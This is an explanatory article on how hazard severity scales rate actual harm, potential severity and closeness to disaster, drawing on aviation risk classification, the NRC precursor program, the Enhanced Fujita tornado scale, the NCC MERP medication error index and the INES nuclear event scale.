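# Rating what happened and what could have happened: actual and potential severity in hazard scales

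## What a severity rating can measure

A severity scale is an ordered set of levels for grading harmful or dangerous events. Meteorologists grade tornadoes by the damage they cause, hospitals grade medication errors and injuries to patients, and nuclear regulators, aviation authorities and software security teams have their own scales. These scales look similar, with numbers, letters or colours running from trivial to catastrophic, but their levels measure different things. On some scales, the level depends only on the harm an event did. On others, it depends on the harm the event could have done or how close it came to doing it, so an event that hurt nobody can rank above one that killed someone.

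Aviation has separate terms for actual and potential severity. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, defines an accident by its results: someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft has major damage, or it goes missing. *30 years of investigating serious incidents*, a retrospective by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, gives ICAO's definition of a "serious incident", which requires circumstances that indicate "a high probability of an accident". The difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result".

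### Three quantities

*Actual consequences* are the harm or damage an event caused. Investigators can usually establish them by inspection and counting, but somebody must still decide what to count. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which manages the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), faced this choice in rating accidents where people are evacuated. A prompt evacuation after a reactor accident can keep radiation doses low, so a rating based on doses would understate a grave accident. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) therefore includes criteria for the upper levels based on the amount of radioactive material released.

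*Potential severity*, written *C*, is the harm an event could have caused had it gone further. It does not measure how likely that was. Rating it requires choosing a scenario, and one can imagine almost any minor problem on an airliner killing everyone aboard. Practical schemes therefore use the worst credible outcome, the most serious result that could realistically have followed. *The common European risk classification scheme* (ERCS), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), uses the phrase "worst likely accident outcome". In ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance on a method for airlines, the analyst supposes that the event had escalated into an accident and names the most credible result, which ICAO notes is subtly different from naming the worst one.

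*Closeness*, written *p*, is the chance that the event would have gone on to reach *C*, given what had already failed. To estimate it, the analyst keeps the failures as they were and treats whatever worked on the day as something that might not have worked. Closeness therefore differs from the chance of the accident before anything failed, which was presumably tiny, and from its chance in hindsight, which is nil because the accident did not happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates a figure of this kind, the conditional core damage probability, in its Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), it is the probability of damage to the reactor core given the initiating event that actually occurred, such as a reactor trip or a loss of power from the grid.

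The two numbers have to refer to the same scenario. If an aircraft slides off a runway, the chance that somebody gets bruised may be high, but the chance that the cabin burns with everyone inside is much lower. An analyst who takes *C* from the fire and *p* from the bruises gets a figure that describes no possible scenario.

### Expected harm

The product *p* × *C* is the expected harm, or the average harm if the same situation, with the same failures, arose many times. This is the old engineering notion of risk, which ICAO describes as the probability of an accident times the losses per accident. Three invented events illustrate it. The letters that name them are only labels, and *C* still means potential severity.

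| Event | Deaths | Further deaths possible | Chance of reaching them | Expected further deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Event B | 0 | 150 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 × 150 = 15 |
| Event C | 0 | 150 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 × 150 = 0.015 |

Event A killed one person and could not have been worse. Events B and C had the same actual consequences and the same potential severity but differed a thousandfold in closeness, so a rating that leaves out *p* would be the same for both.

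The figure of 15 is an average, not a forecast, because Event B would have killed either 150 people or nobody. Real events tend to have several possible endings, and the full expected harm is the sum over all of them, *p*₁*C*₁ + *p*₂*C*₂ and so on. If Event B had carried a separate 3 in 10 chance of killing ten people, that would add three expected deaths, for a total of 18. The aviation schemes use one representative ending, which is quicker but leaves out the expected harm from the others.

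Multiplying *p* by *C* also involves a value judgement, because it makes a 1 in 10 chance of 150 deaths exactly as bad as 15 certain deaths. Someone who thinks a single disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread out has a reason to want *p* and *C* reported separately. EASA does this, using a letter for severity and a digit for the strength of the remaining safeguards.

A scale need not use all three quantities. If it rates only actual consequences, two raters looking at the same wreckage have the same evidence. But such a scale is less useful where harm is rare. Most nuclear events are failures of equipment or procedure, and many of them hurt nobody. The IAEA argues that rating by actual consequences alone would put all of those harmless events at Level 0, so nobody could use the scale to tell the worrying ones from the trivial ones.

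Potential severity alone is a fallback for cases where nobody can estimate *p*. Closeness alone is enough where *C* hardly varies. The NRC's program, for example, considers one bad outcome, core damage, and ranks events by its probability. EASA's scheme combines *p* and *C* to address the safety risk of an occurrence "and not its actual outcome", in the words of SKYbrary's *Regulation 2020/2034 supplementing Regulation 376/2014 as regards risk classification scheme* (2022), a summary on an aviation safety reference site. INES uses the actual outcome as well as *p* and *C*, but it rates events without actual consequences no higher than Level 3, just below the levels that the IAEA calls accidents, because they involve only an increased likelihood of an accident.

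### Barriers, near misses and precursors

A barrier is anything that can stop an event from becoming an accident: equipment, a procedure, a warning, a person's action. Defence in depth is the use of several independent barriers, so that one failure does not cause an accident. Barriers matter to ratings because analysts seldom know *p* directly and infer it from those that remained. Hong Kong's air accident investigator, the AAIA, holds that an accident may have been highly probable if "few or no safety defences" remained. EASA lists eight kinds of barrier and weights them instead of counting each equally. Aircraft and equipment design is first, with a weight of 5. "Protections", near the bottom, has a weight of 1 and includes "providence", meaning luck.

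A near miss is an event that did little or no harm but could have done serious harm had one or a few things gone differently. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), a committee paper for a workshop on accident precursors, defines it more strictly as an almost complete progression of events that one other event would have turned into an accident. A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to an accident, whether or not anyone noticed danger at the time. A standby pump that sat broken for a month while nobody needed it is a precursor but hardly a near miss. The Academy treats a near miss as a particularly severe kind of precursor.

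People use "precursor" loosely, which affects what ends up in the statistics. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) counts as precursors all the "building blocks" of accidents, meaning the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to them. The NRC reserves the word for cases where the probability of core damage, or the increase in it, is at least about one in a million. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), a chapter in the same Academy volume, applies it to an event that would have had serious consequences under slightly different conditions, which is close to what other people call a near miss. These differences come partly from the industries' histories. Airlines work from a shared experience of what a near miss is like, such as two aircraft almost colliding, while nuclear and chemical plants, as the National Academy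 of Engineering also notes, inherited an engineering assumption that only chance separates near accidents from real ones.

Event B looks like a near miss by most of these standards, but Event C is harder to classify. Suppose a single, extremely reliable valve stood between Event C and 150 deaths. The event was then one step from disaster, even though the chance of disaster was only 1 in 10,000. Nearness can be measured by the number of steps remaining or by probability, and *p* is a measure of probability.

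### One event or a standing danger

An event rating applies to one past event. A standing danger, such as a design flaw, a difficult airport or a hole in a piece of software, exists whether or not anything has happened yet, and rating it fully requires knowing how often it will cause trouble. ICAO's event method deliberately leaves out this frequency. The score covers only the event being rated, and the working group that devised the method supplied a separate one for standing issues. *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a set of ICAO training slides, says that the analyst considers the remaining barriers and not the probability of the event itself.

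The omission can reverse a comparison. Suppose an industry has 2,000 events like Event C every year and one like Event B every ten years. Events like C then account for 2,000 × 0.015 = 30 expected deaths a year, and events like B for 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5, even though Event B was far more alarming on the day.

Some cases fall between the two. When a plant operator finds that safety equipment was out of service, but nothing happened that required it, the NRC calculates the increase in the probability of core damage over the whole period of the fault. Unlike the rating for a sudden event, this rating depends on how long the fault lasted. If a reactor trip coincided with the fault, the NRC calculates both figures and uses the higher one.

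### Levels and what they hide

Most scales report a level, not a quantity. An ordinal scale only ranks the levels, so Level 3 is worse than Level 2 by an unstated amount, and adding or averaging levels has no clear meaning. On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed factor, usually ten. For example, the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* uses colour bands for core damage probability: green below one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red from there on.

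The IAEA likewise designed INES so that severity would rise about tenfold with each level. A single death from radiation is rated Level 4, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident Level 5 and Chernobyl Level 7. If each step really is tenfold, ten events at one level are together as severe as one event at the next, and an analyst can convert the levels into quantities and add them up. EASA publishes a table for this conversion, in which each step closer to an accident multiplies an event's value by ten.

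### What the rating is for

Ratings are used for different purposes, which require measuring different quantities. INES is meant to tell the public how significant an event was. The IAEA advises officials to state the confirmed consequences, to say clearly when there were none, and to issue a provisional rating if some facts are not yet known. A scale that ranked a harmless fault above a death would be hard to explain to the public, which is a reason to rate actual consequences. The IAEA also warns against using INES to compare the safety of plants or countries, because events at Level 2 and above are few and countries differ in how they report minor ones.

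The number of casualties is a poor guide for choosing what to investigate. According to a working paper at ICAO, states investigate serious incidents with minimal consequences so that the lessons can prevent later accidents with injuries and damage. *p* and *C* matter most in deciding which events to investigate. Under NRC guidance (2023), staff use fixed criteria, alone or with a risk calculation, to decide whether an event gets a special inspection or one of two larger kinds of investigation. The NRC expects these calculations within several days, so they are rougher than the ones its precursor program produces later.

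A pilot or mechanic has to decide whether to report an event even earlier, when they may know very little about *p*. European aviation law therefore defines an occurrence broadly. *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Poralla, 2026) describes it as any safety-related event which endangers an aircraft or a person or which, "if not corrected or addressed, could endanger" them. This definition includes potential severity but takes almost no account of closeness, although the duty to report applies only to occurrences that represent a significant risk. Setting the reporting threshold involves a trade-off. The National Academy of Engineering observes that if it is too high, significant events go unreported, especially ones that nobody anticipated. If it is too low, false alarms can overwhelm the system and people come to think it has little value.

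Measuring a trend requires many events and a quantity that can be summed. Accidents are too rare for this, so the NRC tests whether the rate of precursors, which are much more common, is rising or falling. Airlines can instead add up the risk values of their events to get the total risk they ran in the past. The two methods can show opposite trends. A year with one Event B and 100 Event Cs has 101 precursors and 16.5 expected deaths. If the following year has 500 Event Cs and no Event B, the number of precursors rises nearly fivefold while expected deaths fall to 7.5.

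Ratings also affect decisions about blame. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries and concluded that reporting systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports. They distinguish harm events from near misses, and both from hazards, the underlying conditions that can lead to either. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an "AI hazard" more broadly, as any event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so, which includes near misses.

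The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), one of the main scales, grades flaws in software, so it rates a standing danger.

| Scale | Actual consequences | Potential severity (*C*) | Closeness (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado damage scale | Yes | No | No |
| Medical harm scales | Yes | Generally no | Generally no |
| INES (nuclear) | Yes | Yes, up to Level 3 | Yes, up to Level 3 |
| ERCS (European aviation) | No | Yes | Yes, from remaining barriers |
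| NRC precursor program | No | Fixed: core damage | Yes, as a probability |
| CVSS (software flaws) | No | Yes | No; ease of attack instead |
| OECD AI incidents and hazards | Yes, for incidents | Yes, for hazards | Only that harm is plausible |

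## Scales that grade observed damage and harm

The Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale rates tornadoes from EF0 to EF5. Each level is a range of wind speeds, but meteorologists can rarely measure the wind inside a tornado at ground level, so they estimate it afterwards from the damage. Gilbert (2026), in *Here’s how we find out how strong tornadoes were*, explains that tornadoes are too small and short-lived for ordinary radar and weather stations to measure reliably. The United States has about 1,200 tornadoes a year, and each one is rated.

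| Level | Estimated three-second gust (mph) |
|---|---|
| EF0 | 65–85 |
| EF1 | 86–110 |
| EF2 | 111–135 |
| EF3 | 136–165 |
| EF4 | 166–200 |
| EF5 | Over 200 |

National Weather Service survey teams assign the official ratings. A team first chooses a damage indicator, which is a type of building or object that the tornado hit. The 28 indicators include small barns, family houses, shopping malls, transmission towers and trees. The team then judges the degree of damage, from the first visible damage to complete destruction. Each degree has an expected wind speed, a lower one for weak construction and a higher one for strong construction. The team picks a speed within that range, does the same for other structures along the path, and assigns the level that fits the highest speed.

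Gilbert gives the example of a small barn that a tornado has completely destroyed, which is the highest of the eight degrees of damage for that indicator. If the builders followed the code, the expected wind speed is 112 mph, which is EF2. A badly built barn could have collapsed at 94 mph, which is EF1, and a well-built one would have needed 131 mph. Because the scale has no higher degree of damage for barns, 131 mph is also the highest wind speed a barn can indicate, so a 250 mph tornado that hit only barns would leave no standard evidence for a rating above EF2.

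A tornado's EF rating also depends on the worst damage at any one point, not on total damage or deaths. A tornado that demolishes one solid house can therefore get the same rating as one that demolishes a suburb, even though the scale is outcome-based.

### A violent tornado over open land

On 31 May 2013, a tornado 2.6 miles wide, the widest on record, crossed the countryside near El Reno, Oklahoma. According to the National Weather Service, a University of Oklahoma research radar detected winds of at least 295 mph very close to the surface, far above the EF5 threshold. But those winds were in sub-vortices, small whirls inside the main tornado, and none of the intense ones hit a structure. Surveyors rated 257 damage indicators and found no damage that supported a rating above EF3.

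The tornado's rating changed twice. National Geographic reported that the four surveyors agreed on EF3 but acknowledged that much of the path lay over empty fields. Two radar groups then shared their measurements, and the local forecast office raised the rating to EF5. Claims Journal's *NWS Officially Rates Oklahoma Tornado EF3, Not EF5* (2013) reports that the National Weather Service had gone back to EF3 by September because its policy was to base ratings on ground surveys of damage. NOAA's monthly summary, *May 2013 Tornado Occurrences*, lists it as an EF5.

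Eight people died in the tornado, all in vehicles. Three were storm researchers whose car took a direct hit from a sub-vortex. The deaths did not affect the tornado's EF3 rating. The wrecked car did not affect it either, because vehicles are not among the 28 damage indicators.

### Radar measurements and damage ratings

El Reno could have been atypical. Checking this requires wind measurements from many tornadoes that also have official ratings. In *Supercell tornadoes are much stronger and wider than damage-based ratings indicate*, Wurman, Kosiba and colleagues (2021) used data from truck-mounted radars that followed storms across the Great Plains from 1995 to 2006. They analysed 120 tornadoes from supercells, the rotating thunderstorms that produce most destructive tornadoes, and confidently matched 82 of them to official ratings.

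The official ratings were on average about 1.5 levels too low, or roughly 45 mph. Depending on how strictly the researchers filtered the radar data, 77% to 86% of the tornadoes were underrated by at least one level, and 18% to 25% by three or more. At most 6% had a lower level by radar than by damage.

Part of the gap came from tornadoes that nobody had surveyed in detail, which the Weather Service rated EF0 by default. A small tornado in rural Nebraska on 22 May 2004 may have been one of these. Radar measured its winds at about 183 mph, or EF4, but its official rating was EF0. Missing surveys cannot explain the whole gap, though, because the average shortfall was still 1.2 levels among the 45 tornadoes officially rated EF1 or higher.

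Wurman and colleagues also found that 20% to 25% of the tornadoes they measured had winds capable of EF4 or EF5 damage, but only 7% of the 82 matched tornadoes had official ratings that high. Among all official ratings in the same region and season, the share was 1%, but comparing against that figure exaggerates the problem because the radar crews sought out the most dangerous storms.

Radar measurements also have errors. The fastest gusts radar detects can last less than a second, while the EF scale uses three-second gusts, and researchers have a poor understanding of how long a gust must last to damage a building. The team also had to adjust for motion that radar cannot detect, although 13% to 21% of the tornadoes reached EF4 or EF5 speeds even without the adjustments. Most of the measurements came from more than 60 metres up, well above rooftops. That height probably does not inflate them,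 since *The strongest winds in tornadoes are very near the ground* (Kosiba and Wurman, 2023) found that winds tend to be weaker higher up.

Underrating is also more likely to be found on the Plains, because tornadoes there have so little to hit. Wurman and colleagues expect a smaller gap in the more densely populated Southeast. *How fast are the fastest winds on Earth?*, from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), summarises a later NSSL study that included more varied terrain. The study compared damage ratings with data from fixed weather radars for 105 tornadoes between 2011 and 2023. Radar again tended to give higher wind speeds, and the difference grew with the strength of the tornado, as one would expect if building damage stops increasing above a certain wind speed. The researchers caution that they do not know exactly how wind speeds at radar height relate to those the EF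 scale estimates. The evidence that damage ratings run low seems good, but the size of the error is less certain.

### Changes in rating practice since 2025

In October 2025 the Weather Service raised a tornado's rating to EF5 on evidence that is not on the standard list. The tornado had hit Enderlin, North Dakota, on 20 June and killed three people. It was the first EF5 in the United States in 12 years (Raza, 2025, *Weather service*, Associated Press).

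The initial survey had found damage at the high end of EF3 and too few indicators to justify a higher rating. But the tornado had derailed 33 railway cars. It tipped over loaded grain hoppers weighing about 286,000 pounds each and threw an empty tanker weighing about 72,000 pounds about 145 metres. Western University's *CSSL/NTP assists NWS with rating historic EF5 tornado in US* (2025) describes how engineers used a 2024 study of flying debris to work out the wind speed. In that study, throwing a large, compact object more than 50 metres generally took EF5 winds. The official statement, which EarthSky reproduced, put the maximum wind speed at more than 210 mph.

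The upgrade widened the kinds of damage that can count, but the rating was still based on damage. At El Reno, the agency had much more direct evidence of extreme winds but did not use it. The Enderlin tornado would presumably have stayed at EF3 if a train had not happened to be on the track.

American engineers and meteorologists have been drafting a broader revision since 2014. *On the Current Revision of the EF-Scale* describes it as a standard with more damage indicators and more degrees of damage. One reason for the revision is that surveyors underestimate the highest winds in rural areas. *The Development of New Dis for the EF-Scale* explains that this happens because open country has few objects that can register such winds. The drafters also planned chapters on radar measurements and tree-fall patterns. Western University's *How are tornadoes rated using the EF scale?* says the new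 version "may be ready" for the 2026 storm season, but Gilbert, writing in June 2026, still describes surveys that use the list of 28 damage indicators.

### The strength of a hazard and its potential severity

The radar figure for El Reno is a wind speed, which measures the strength of the hazard rather than its potential severity. Potential severity is an amount of harm, so it also depends on who and what the wind could have reached. A 100 mph tornado heading for a campsite with 2,000 people in tents would have greater potential severity than a 250 mph tornado crossing a prairie with no one for 30 miles around.

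The El Reno tornado passed just south of the town and its airport, so a direct hit on the town is an obvious candidate for the worst credible outcome. To rate that outcome, an analyst would need to know how many people were at home, how well their houses were built and how many had shelter. To rate closeness, the analyst would also need to know how likely the tornado was to take that path. A different path was plausible, because the tornado turned abruptly north and later made a loop, but its probability can't be determined from the tornado's width or wind speed.

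A tornado scale based on radar would rate a tornado's winds regardless of what was in its path, but it would still rate what happened rather than what could have happened. That might be enough for an engineer designing a school, who needs to know how strong tornadoes get whether or not they hit anyone. Wurman and colleagues argue that hazard maps and building codes should allow for the stronger winds they found.

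### Where a medication error stops

In 1996, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US body, saw a need for standard categories of medication errors. Its index classifies an error "according to the severity of the outcome" (NCC MERP, 2022), using nine categories that start below the point of harm.

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances or events had the capacity to cause an error |
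| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | The error reached the patient, and staff had to monitor to confirm there was no harm or intervene to prevent it |
| E | Temporary harm that required intervention |
| F | Temporary harm that required a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed intervention to sustain life |
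| I | The patient died |

Suppose a doctor means to prescribe 5 mg of morphine but types 50. If the pharmacist notices and corrects the order, the error is Category B. If the pharmacist misses it and a nurse gives the full dose, but the patient is unharmed, the error is Category D if staff had to monitor the patient or intervene, and Category C if they didn't. D is more likely after a tenfold dose of morphine, because staff who discovered the mistake would watch the patient's breathing and perhaps give an antidote. If the patient dies and the overdose may have contributed, the error is Category I.

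The doctor made the same mistake each time, but how far it got varied. The order of questions on the decision chart from NCC MERP (2001) reflects this difference. The user has to establish whether an error occurred, whether it reached the patient and whether it contributed to a death.

The lower categories therefore grade some harmless events, unlike the EF scale, which cannot grade a tornado that leaves no trace. They rank these events by how far the error travelled, which is related to closeness. In a hypothetical 1,000 of these morphine orders, pharmacists stop 990, ten reach patients, and one of those ten patients dies. An order that the pharmacist caught had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in death before the check, and an order that got past the pharmacy had a 1 in 10 chance. For this one error, the step from B to C or D marks a hundredfold increase in closeness.

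The comparison fails when the drugs differ. A tenfold overdose of a harmless vitamin that reaches the patient is Category C, while the morphine order that the pharmacist caught is Category B. The vitamin error ranks higher although it could not have killed anyone. The index does not measure potential severity, and some hospital schemes add a separate score for it.

Category H is a partial exception at the other end. If a patient's heart stops and staff revive them, the case goes in H even if the patient recovers completely, one category above G, which covers permanent harm. The patient in H was harmed, but the category depends on how close that harm came to being fatal.

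### The case for grading outcomes

The main advantage of an outcome-based scale is that other people can examine the evidence for a rating, which they can't do for damage that only could have happened. For El Reno, the National Weather Service published photographs of individual buildings, each labeled with a damage level. An engineer who thinks a collapsed wall was badly anchored can use the photograph to argue for a lower wind speed.

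Some outcomes are harder to grade. NCC MERP (2022) counts emotional and psychological impairment as harm, along with pain, and a chart may not record these. Several of its categories require only that the error "may have contributed" to the harm. If a very ill patient dies after a wrong dose, reviewers are rating an actual death, but they must still judge whether the dose played a part, and they may disagree.

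A uniform rule also makes events comparable, which is the best defence of the El Reno decision that otherwise looks unreasonable. Research radars measure only a small fraction of tornadoes. If a radar reading could raise the official rating whenever one was available, tornadoes near a research team would get higher ratings than identical ones elsewhere, and a year with more radar trucks would seem to have had more violent weather. The Weather Service did sometimes use radar before 2013, and Wurman and colleagues think this reduced the gap they found.

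People who study trends depend on this consistency. Pielke (2026), in *Tornado Damage and Frequency*, finds that the number of US tornadoes rated at level 3 or above fell from an average of 49 a year in 1975–1984 to 26 a year in 2015–2024. Development is unlikely to explain the fall, because the country gained many more buildings for tornadoes to damage, which should have pushed ratings up. The 2007 change from the original Fujita scale to the EF scale is a more likely explanation. Pielke notes that most analysts think surveyors rate the same damage somewhat lower on the EF scale. A damage scale can support comparisons over decades only if its rules stay the same, and the method used at Enderlin changes them again.

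### The case against

One objection is that the level depends on luck. The doctor who typed 50 instead of 5 was no more careful on the day the pharmacist noticed. If a hospital network has 20 such orders a year and investigates only fatal errors, it will wait on average for 1,000 orders, or 50 years, before it looks at why doctors keep typing the wrong dose. Knowing the outcome can also distort how people judge the decisions that led to it, an effect psychologists call outcome bias.

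Luck matters less when there are many events, because the good and bad luck mostly cancel out. A national database with 100,000 of these morphine errors would contain about 100 deaths, enough to estimate the danger from outcomes alone, with little need to ask what might have happened in each case.

Open land can make a tornado's damage rating too low but not too high, because a strong wind leaves little damage where there is little to hit. Adding more rural tornadoes to the database therefore does not cancel out the error. Correcting it requires measuring the wind in another way.

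Outcome ratings also leave out what prevented the harm. A tenfold overdose is rated B whether it was stopped by a pharmacy computer that blocks all such overdoses or by a pharmacist who happened to glance at the screen. The hospital should respond differently to the two cases, because the computer will probably stop the next overdose, while the pharmacist might miss it.

All these problems get worse as serious harm gets rarer. A hospital that makes thousands of medication errors can learn a good deal from the few that hurt someone, but a nuclear plant has too few accidents to learn much this way.

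## How the nuclear event scale credits weakened safeguards

INES, the nuclear event scale, grades harm, as the tornado and medication scales do, but it also rates harmless events that weakened the safeguards against an accident. Such events can reach Level 3. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created the scale in 1990 and included potential consequences from the start, because harmless events would otherwise all be Level 0.

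### Two routes to a rating

Raters separately assess an event's effects on people and the environment, on the radiological barriers of a large facility, and on defence in depth, then use the highest of the three levels. The IAEA classes the first two kinds of effect as "actual consequences". A reactor core that melts inside an intact containment building therefore counts as an actual consequence rather than a near miss, even if no radioactive material escapes.

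| Level | Name | Harm or release that is enough for this level | Can a harmless event reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | None | Yes |
| 1 | Anomaly | A member of the public exceeds the annual dose limit | Yes |
| 2 | Incident | A member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts | Yes |
| 3 | Serious incident | One person has a non-lethal radiation injury, such as a burn | Yes |
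| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One person dies from radiation | No |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Four people die, or a release exceeds about 500 terabecquerels | No |
| 6 | Serious accident | A release exceeds about 5,000 terabecquerels | No |
| 7 | Major accident | A release exceeds about 50,000 terabecquerels | No |

The sievert is a unit of radiation dose and the becquerel a unit of radioactivity. The release figures are for iodine-131 or an equivalent amount of another substance.

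The rating also rises with the number of people exposed. For doses too low to cause injury, it rises by one level if ten or more people exceed the dose threshold and by two levels if 100 or more do. For example, an event is Level 2 if one member of the public receives 20 millisieverts and Level 3 if 15 people do. For injuries and deaths, the rating rises by one level if more than three people are affected and by two if more than about 30 are.

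Even this route is slightly counterfactual, because raters include doses that "could have easily been received". If a radioactive source comes loose from its shielding during transport, raters estimate the dose that drivers and package handlers might have received without knowing it. The IAEA tells raters not to invent a scenario different from the one that occurred.

### A reactor at power

If every safeguard at an operating power reactor failed, the result could be an accident of Level 5 or above. Potential severity is therefore about the same for every event, so the IAEA's method for these reactors considers only how close an event came to an accident. Raters ask whether anything happened that required the safety systems to act, how often such a thing happens, and how well the systems could have responded. Unlike the NRC's precursor program, the method doesn't use calculated probabilities.

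An initiator is an event, such as a loss of grid power, that disturbs normal operation and requires the safety systems to respond. The IAEA sorts initiators by their assumed frequency in the plant's safety analysis. *Expected* initiators have a chance of more than 1 in 100 a year, *possible* ones between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and *unlikely* ones 1 in 10,000 or less.

Raters then judge the safety function that the initiator challenges, or would have challenged. The three basic functions are controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material. Several systems may serve the same function, so losing one may not matter much. The function is *full* if everything the designers provided for that initiator works. It is at the *minimum* if the plant has just enough working equipment to be allowed to keep running under its operating rules, perhaps for a limited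 time. It is *adequate* if the plant has fallen below that minimum but could still perform the function, and *inadequate* if no system could.

| State of the safety function | Initiator occurred: expected | Initiator occurred: possible | Initiator occurred: unlikely | No initiator: expected | No initiator: possible | No initiator: unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
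| Minimum | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adequate | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Inadequate | 3+ | 3+ | 3+ | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last three columns, the frequency is that of the initiator the weakened function was meant to handle. "3+" means an accident has happened, so raters grade its consequences, which may raise the rating above Level 3. Where the table lists two levels, raters choose based on how much spare capacity was left.

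The IAEA illustrates the method with a reactor that has four diesel generators for emergency power. Losing the grid is an expected initiator. If the grid fails and all four diesels start, the event is Level 0 because the plant worked as designed. If one diesel fails a routine test while the grid and the other three are available, the event is also Level 0. But if staff discover that all four diesels have been out of order for a month, the event is probably Level 3, provided that the plant had no other safeguard. The grid did not fail during that month, but if it had, nothing else would have prevented an accident.

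Another of the IAEA's examples involves a similar lapse but gets a much lower rating. At a station with two reactors, staff closed four valves on the containment spray system for a test on 9 October and forgot to reopen them. The system sprays water inside the reactor building after a major leak. One reactor returned to power on 14 October and ran for 18 days before a monthly check found the closed valves on 1 November. The event is rated Level 1 because the reactor would have needed the spray only after a large loss of coolant, which is an unlikely initiator, and a different system could still have done the same job.

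The other system made no difference to that rating. For an unlikely initiator that did not occur, the table gives Level 1 whether the safety function was adequate or inadequate. The IAEA explains that it would otherwise have rated an adequate function Level 0 here, but was unwilling to rate any breach of the operating minimum that low. Two events can therefore get the same level even if one came much closer to an accident.

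The initiator did occur in an example where a plant lost grid power after a tornado damaged its transmission lines. The reactor shut down and the diesel generators received a signal to start, but they failed to connect to the plant's essential circuits. Later attempts to use them also failed, because the bottles of compressed air that start the engines were empty. Four hours after the shutdown, the plant lost all power for 30 minutes. Water kept circulating through the core by natural convection, and nobody was hurt. The IAEA treats the loss of the grid, not the tornado, as the initiator. It judges that cooling was only just adequate because the blackout was short, and rates the event at Level 3.

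### Rare initiators and long outages

An initiator's rarity lowers the rating in the half of the table for initiators that did not occur, because a plant unprepared for a very rare event is in less danger than one unprepared for a common event. Rarity raises the rating in the other half, where the initiator did occur, so an unlikely initiator is Level 2 even when every safety system works perfectly.

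Rating an event higher because its initiator was unlikely is odd if the rating is supposed to measure how close the event came to an accident. Once a pipe has burst, the chance that the emergency cooling will fail does not depend on how rare burst pipes are. The IAEA's reason is that preventing initiators is itself an important part of defence in depth, and an initiator that should almost never occur is evidence that prevention has failed. It also notes that plants tend to have less spare equipment for unlikely initiators, which does affect how close an accident was. But the first reason concerns how well people designed and ran the plant, so a Level 2 given for an unlikely initiator does not necessarily mean that an accident was close.

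The method also takes little account of time. The IAEA acknowledges that the rating should, strictly, depend on the chance of an initiator while the safeguard was missing, but its table leaves out how long the safeguard was missing. Suppose a plant loses its grid connection once every ten years on average. If its diesels are all out of order for a week, the chance that it will need them that week is about 1 in 500. If they are out of order for a year, the chance is about 1 in 10. The method rates both events Level 3. Raters may consider a lower level only when the outage was very short compared with the interval between tests, such as a couple of hours for equipment that staff test monthly.

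In another example, a short outage still received a high rating. In very cold weather, ice partly blocked a station's water intake, and all four of its auxiliary generators tripped. One reactor kept running for about an hour with no on-site emergency supply. The IAEA rates this as Level 3 and does not lower the rating for the short duration, because the same cold weather was disturbing the grid. The reactor lost its grid connection about an hour after the first auxiliary generator came back. Using an average frequency for grid failures would have greatly understated the danger at the time.

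### Defects and the one-level increase

Some defects, such as a crack in a pipe, could become an initiator or a safety system failure but have not yet done so. Raters first rate the event that would have occurred if the defect had led to a failure, given the safeguards available at the time. They then use their judgement to reduce the level according to how likely that failure was. The corroded reactor lid that workers found at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002 was a defect of this general kind.

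The IAEA's example is a leak in a line that injects emergency cooling water, so small that only humidity measurements detected it. The inspection program did not cover that section of the line. A complete failure there would have caused a large loss of coolant, an unlikely initiator. Because the safety systems were fully available, that failure would have been rated Level 2. The pipe only leaked, which reduces the rating to Level 1. But inspectors also found similar, smaller defects in the other injection lines, so the final rating is Level 2.

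That last step uses three "additional factors", as the IAEA calls them. A *common cause* is a single fault that could disable several safeguards together. *Procedural inadequacies* include wrong instructions to operators and gaps in inspection. *Safety culture* covers signs that an organisation does not take safety seriously enough, such as knowingly breaking its operating rules. These factors can add only one level in total, however many apply, and they can't take a harmless event above Level 3.

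A common cause deserves extra weight because it can defeat a piece of equipment and its spares at once. If four power units each fail independently once in 100 demands, all four will fail together once in 100 million. That calculation doesn't hold if one voltage surge can reach all four. In a similar case, a fault in a plant's switchyard cut it off from the main grid and raised the voltage on its generator circuits to about 120% of normal. The surge tripped two of the four units that supply uninterrupted power, and without them two of the four emergency diesels could not connect. The control room lost many of its instruments. The remaining equipment was more than enough to keep the core covered, and after about 20 minutes operators manually connected the affected circuits to another supply.

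The basic rating was Level 1, because the plant's rules allowed two of the four trains to be unavailable for a limited time. Investigators found that the surge could easily have disabled all four power units, which would have left operators about 40 minutes to work out how to connect the diesels by hand. The IAEA adds a level for a common cause, so the final rating was Level 2. The rule allows no more than one extra level, which seems small for a fault that could have removed every backup at once.

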